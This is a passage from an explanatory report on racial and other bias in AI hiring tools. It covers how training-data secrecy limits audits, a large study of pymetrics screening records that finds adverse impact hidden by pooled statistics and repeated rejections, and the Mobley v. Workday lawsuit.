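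The face-analysis companies may have had an easier task than language model developers. Their software performed one function, and each photograph had a label for measuring errors. A language model can rate tone, rank applicants or advise patients, and a correction for one of these tasks may not work for the others.

Openness has been more clearly useful for finding bias and testing corrections, since audits of training text and edits to models' activations both depended on it. But someone still has to apply a correction. The first Olmo model had occupational stereotypes even though it was released with its training data.

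A proper test of whether disclosure reduces bias could start with 20 models of similar quality, each from a different developer, since a company might otherwise apply what it learned from one model to another. Researchers would audit all of them privately, then publish the results for ten chosen at random, including the developers' names. A year later they would test the models' successors with new questions, so that developers could not prepare for the old ones. If bias fell more among the ten named models, publicity would be the likely reason.

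The Transparency Index is a partial test of whether public pressure increases disclosure, though not of whether it reduces discrimination. After the first edition, the average score rose from 37 to 58, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Participation later fell, which suggests that this pressure may not last.

### Reasons for secrecy and how auditors could work around them

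Developers have understandable reasons for keeping training data secret. A good mixture of text is expensive to develop, and competitors could copy it. Copyright suits also deter disclosure, as Wan and colleagues point out, because a list of sources may help someone sue. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such suit. Publishing the text itself could expose personal information, and describing the filters in detail could help people get spam or malicious material past them.

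Competition and copyright law do not fully explain how little companies disclose. IBM faces both, but it earned every point for training data and gives outsiders such as auditors access to that data. Its situation is somewhat different because it sells to businesses, which may demand assurances that ordinary chatbot users do not. Still, IBM shows that a company can disclose much more and stay in the market.

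The arguments for secrecy are also weaker for facts relevant to discrimination. A copyright dispute depends on which works a developer used, but an auditor looking for a skewed filter mainly needs to know what share of each group's text the filter removed. A developer could publish that share without naming a website, revealing anyone's personal details or disclosing how it trains its models.

An auditor could calculate it inside the company. To estimate a removal rate of around 37% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 400 genuine documents in the dialect. Suppose that a classifier labels 0.03% of the raw pages as African American English and is right about 40% of them. It would have to search about

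400 ÷ 0.4 ÷ 0.0003 = 3.3 million pages,

and native speakers would then have to read the 1,000 pages it labelled. That is a modest amount of work for a company that trains on trillions of tokens. The result would miss any pages that the classifier failed to recognise, but it would reveal far more than "filtered for quality and safety".

Under vetted access, a company that chooses and pays its auditor may pick a lenient one, and New York's experience suggests that bad results may stay private unless publication is compulsory. Regulators could avoid some of these problems by doing the audits themselves. The AI Office can already demand documents and obtain access to models for evaluation, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies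 received requests, which followed several hacking incidents involving AI models, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The office could use the same powers to ask developers what content their filters remove and whose it is.

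## Records of hiring systems in use

No one's job depended on the hiring tests described so far. Studying what happens to real applicants requires records from the companies that screen them, which those companies rarely share with outsiders. One exception is pymetrics, which sells screening software to employers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all of which the software had screened. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information from the paper but not veto its findings.

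### What kind of system it was

The pymetrics software used a separate classifier for each job, not a language model. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. Pymetrics trained each classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in that job from those of random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the software recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 58.2% of applicants passed.

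Twelve of the games were the same for every job, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. Someone who applied to five employers in a year might therefore play only once, and five classifiers would score the same performance.

The study is relevant to two parts of the theory, that many employers rely on one supplier and that applicants and outsiders cannot see the results. Even on these points the comparison with language models is loose, because most employers in the study had a classifier trained on their own staff, whereas employers that use the same language model share all its parameters. Those employers may still write different prompts, though, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. The study provides no evidence on whether web text, quality filters or post-training lead to discrimination in hiring, because its classifiers were not trained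 on web text and did not process anything applicants wrote.

Many employers rely on the same few suppliers of hiring software. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used software from HireVue, as did eight of the ten largest federal agencies.

### Adverse impact, one position at a time

Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact on a group if the position failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was also statistically significant. Their test was

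z = (difference between the two rates) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *p* is the recommendation rate for both groups combined and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. A value of at least 1.96 normally counts as significant. Suppose that 30 people from each group apply and the software recommends 18 from one and 12 from the other. The ratio is 0.67, well below four-fifths, but z is only 1.55, so the position would not count.

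The researchers also made the threshold stricter because they were testing hundreds of positions, some of which would fail by chance. Without this correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6% instead of 10.6%.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
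| Share of the group's members who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most successful one | 11,513 | 29,320 |
| The same number as a share of all the group's applications | 7.45% | 3.75% |

The 25.87% figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions where Black applicants as a group did badly. The software still recommended many of these applicants, so the figure does not mean that it wrongly rejected a quarter of Black applicants. The last row comes closer to measuring the harm.

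Among computing and mathematical positions, 16.7% had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% in sales. Few positions had adverse impact on women as a whole, but 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. This figure is not directly comparable with the 25.87%, because dividing applicants by both race and gender creates more and smaller groups, and the highest rate among them will tend to be higher by chance.

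The researchers expect their figures to be too low, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race and they left out positions where fewer than 30 did. The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. The applicants came from many countries, with London the most common city, so the American law that the test comes from may not apply to many of the positions.

It is unclear why the gaps arose. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) that the paper contains no causal evidence. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures how much risk players will take by having them pop balloons, and someone who lives near the poverty line may have learned to be more careful. The training examples could also contribute, because a classifier trained to find people like the current staff may pass on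 the effects of past hiring. This would be a fault in data quality, though in a dataset of perhaps a few hundred people rather than the trillions of words used to train language models.

The company aimed to remove bias from each model before use, and an earlier study that it funded confirmed that it had done so for seven models. A model can pass such a check during development and still have adverse impact on later applicants.

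### How pooling hides a gap

In its own earlier analysis, pymetrics had found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under American law. The new data gives the same result when all the positions are combined. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, and

52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90,

which passes the four-fifths rule. The disagreement is therefore about whether to combine the positions.

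Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses an imaginary tool to explain the difficulty. The tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The figures below, also invented, show how this could work if equal numbers from each group apply for each kind of job.

| | Group A | Group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
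| Warehouse jobs | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Finance jobs | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Both together | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

The combined figures show no gap between the groups, but group A's selection rate falls below the four-fifths threshold in finance, and group B's does in the warehouse. Group A's higher selection rate for warehouse jobs does not help a group A applicant who wants to be an analyst.

Pooling can also produce a gap when no employer treats the groups differently. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of warehouse applicants and 40% of finance applicants, whatever their group. If three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B apply for warehouse jobs, and the rest apply for finance jobs, the combined rates are 70% and 50%, a ratio of 0.71. Analyzing each position separately avoids both errors but leaves fewer applicants in each comparison.

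Bana told Smith that the researchers found roughly the warehouse and finance pattern, but the published results look less symmetrical. Only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, compared with 82 for Black applicants, so positions that strongly favoured Black applicants were evidently rare. The pooled ratio probably passed mostly because many positions with small gaps diluted the ones with large gaps.

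The same problem could affect official audits. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the guidance for New York City's hiring-audit law appears to let an auditor merge a vendor's data from several employers. This may be another reason nearly all the audits published there reported ratios above 0.8.

### Rejected everywhere

The study's other main finding is about individuals. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4%, or about 21 people, from all ten. The result for four applications is based on far more data. Of those 35,712 applicants, the software recommended rejecting 10% from all four.

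To judge whether these rates are high, the researchers calculated what would happen if each decision were independent of the others. The chance that an applicant fails everywhere is then the product of the rejection rates. For three positions that reject 30%, 40% and 60% of applicants, it is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 7.2%.

If rejections were independent, one person applying to three positions would be rejected from all of them as often as three different people who each applied to one. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the chance of being rejected from all four of four positions would be about 3%, and from all ten of ten about one in 6,000. The researchers used each position's actual rate instead of the average, and found that people were rejected from every position more often than independent rejections would produce, however many applications they made.

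The theory's fifth prediction was that systems with shared components would repeat one another's mistakes about the same people. The study shows repeated outcomes, but not necessarily repeated mistakes, because the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. Employers who decide independently will still agree about a weak candidate. Suppose that each employer rejects 20% of strong applicants and 64% of weak ones, and that half of the applicants are weak. The average rejection rate is 42%, about the same as in the study, but the share who fail four times out of four is

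(0.2⁴ + 0.64⁴) ÷ 2 = 8.5%,

most of the way to the observed 10%. For ten applications, the same assumptions give only 0.6%, well short of 4%, although a wider spread of ability would raise it.

Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by repeating their calculation on an earlier experiment, in which the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The prediction that treated employers' decisions as independent worked well there. Of the invented applicants who applied to four jobs, 28.9% heard from none of the employers, compared with a predicted 33.3%. Bommasani's team concludes that the extra agreement in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

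This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for employers to agree about. A better test would have several unrelated vendors assess the same real applicants and check whether their decisions agree less than those of classifiers from one vendor.

A single vendor could cause even good candidates to be rejected repeatedly in at least two ways. Game results are reused, so one bad performance can count against someone for most of a year. Employers may also share a classifier, and 42 of the classifiers served more than one company. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an applicant to two companies as "getting the same score, twice", which is true only when the two share a classifier. Very few applicants in the data applied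 to such a pair.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 495 classifiers on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 people. Each passed at least 52 of the classifiers, so the vendor had not shut anyone in the sample out of every job it screened for. But those 52 jobs might be in another country or an unsuitable field, so the researchers then drew only from jobs that shared applicants with the jobs a person had actually applied to. A person would need 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

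Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning shared algorithms based on a quick analogy with agriculture, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. Their caution is reasonable because the tools are replacing human judgements that are often idiosyncratic. Ten managers who reject people for ten arbitrary reasons will agree less often than ten managers using the same algorithm, but they won't necessarily treat anyone better. Agreement does most harm when the shared judgement is wrong, and the pymetrics records do not show how often it was wrong.

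### A recommendation is not a job offer

Passing the games only put an application in front of a recruiter, who might still reject it. The later stages of hiring could have narrowed or widened the racial gaps, but the researchers did not know how employers used the recommendations. The researchers treated a failure to recommend as a rejection, because each position attracted about 2,400 applications and nobody was likely to read them all. This assumption is plausible but not certain, and some employers asked for three or five grades instead of a yes or no.

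Adverse impact alone does not show that an employer broke the law, and the researchers could not check whether the games predict performance or whether a fairer test would have worked equally well. Lichtenberg reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

An employer could find out more than the researchers did. Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random selection of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. This could also show whether the good candidates the software would have rejected come mainly from one group.

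### The case against Workday

Lawsuits can also make records public. *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, is the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms behind hiring software, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) adds that some rejections allegedly came within hours. A quick rejection suggests that software was involved, but a simple rule, such as a required degree, could also produce one.

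It is also uncertain whether *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* concerns a language model. A 2025 order in the case describes one of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job advertisement and the applicant's documents and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Either a language model or older software could do this.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Judge Rita Lin has so far mainly decided which claims may proceed, based on whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened.

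| Question | What the applicants allege | Workday's reply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the software disadvantage protected groups? | It harms Black applicants, women, disabled people and people over 40 | It considers only job qualifications | Undecided |
| Did Workday intend this? | Yes | It denies wrongdoing | The judge dismissed the claim |
| Is Workday responsible for rejections? | Employers handed over part of the decision | Its customers decide whom to reject | The judge found the allegation plausible |
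| Does federal age law protect job applicants? | Yes | No | The judge ruled that it does |
| Can applicants sue as a group? | Yes | No, because each job and employer is different | Hearing on March 9, 2027 |

The ruling on responsibility matters most for other vendors. The judge held in 2024 that Workday could count as an "agent" of employers because employers had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. Otherwise, a vendor might escape liability by blaming employers, who might know little about how the software works. In June 2026, she also let a claim proceed alleging that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment.

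The case could be very large. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024, though that figure counts all applications, not just those the disputed tools scored. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse class certification and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. The company argues that for the overwhelming majority of them, there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications.

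### How secrecy affects proof

Not knowing how a hiring system was deployed can weaken an applicant's claim, whether or not the claim is true. Each employer switches the Workday features on or off, and a rejected applicant cannot tell whether they were on. The applicant must get this information from the employer or Workday before anyone can examine whether the score was fair.

The results of a vendor's own tests may also stay secret. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the data from its bias tests, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge denied the request. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Such protection is defensible,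 since companies might avoid looking for bias if the results could be used against them, but it prevents outsiders from checking Workday's claim.

Workday also says that the data the plaintiffs did obtain omits applicants' ages, so their expert could not analyse age, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. It points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from rejection alone, but it is not good evidence that the features are fair, because most applications fail anyway. The 356 million applications in 2024 led to about 27 million job offers, or one for every 13 applications.

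It would be better to compare the gap in interview rates between age groups at employers with and without the feature. Suppose that employers without it interview 30% of younger applicants and 27% of older ones, while similar employers with it interview 30% and 21%. The gap is six points wider where the feature is on, which would suggest that it disadvantages older people. Calculating this requires each applicant's age, whether the feature was on and what happened to the application. If the ages are missing and the vendor and employers control the other data, even a large effect could go unproved.

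A lawsuit over a language model could be even harder. The researchers could rerun pymetrics' classifiers on old game results because the same input always gives the same score. By the time a case over a language model reaches court, the developer may have replaced the model and the employer may have changed its prompt. The model also might not give the same answer twice. Unless someone kept the model, the prompt and the original answers, an expert would be testing a different system from the one that rejected the applicant.

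Few lawsuits so far have challenged employers' use of AI screening. Experts cited in Claims Journal think this may be partly because many applicants don't know when an employer uses it. The small number of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that the software treats people fairly.
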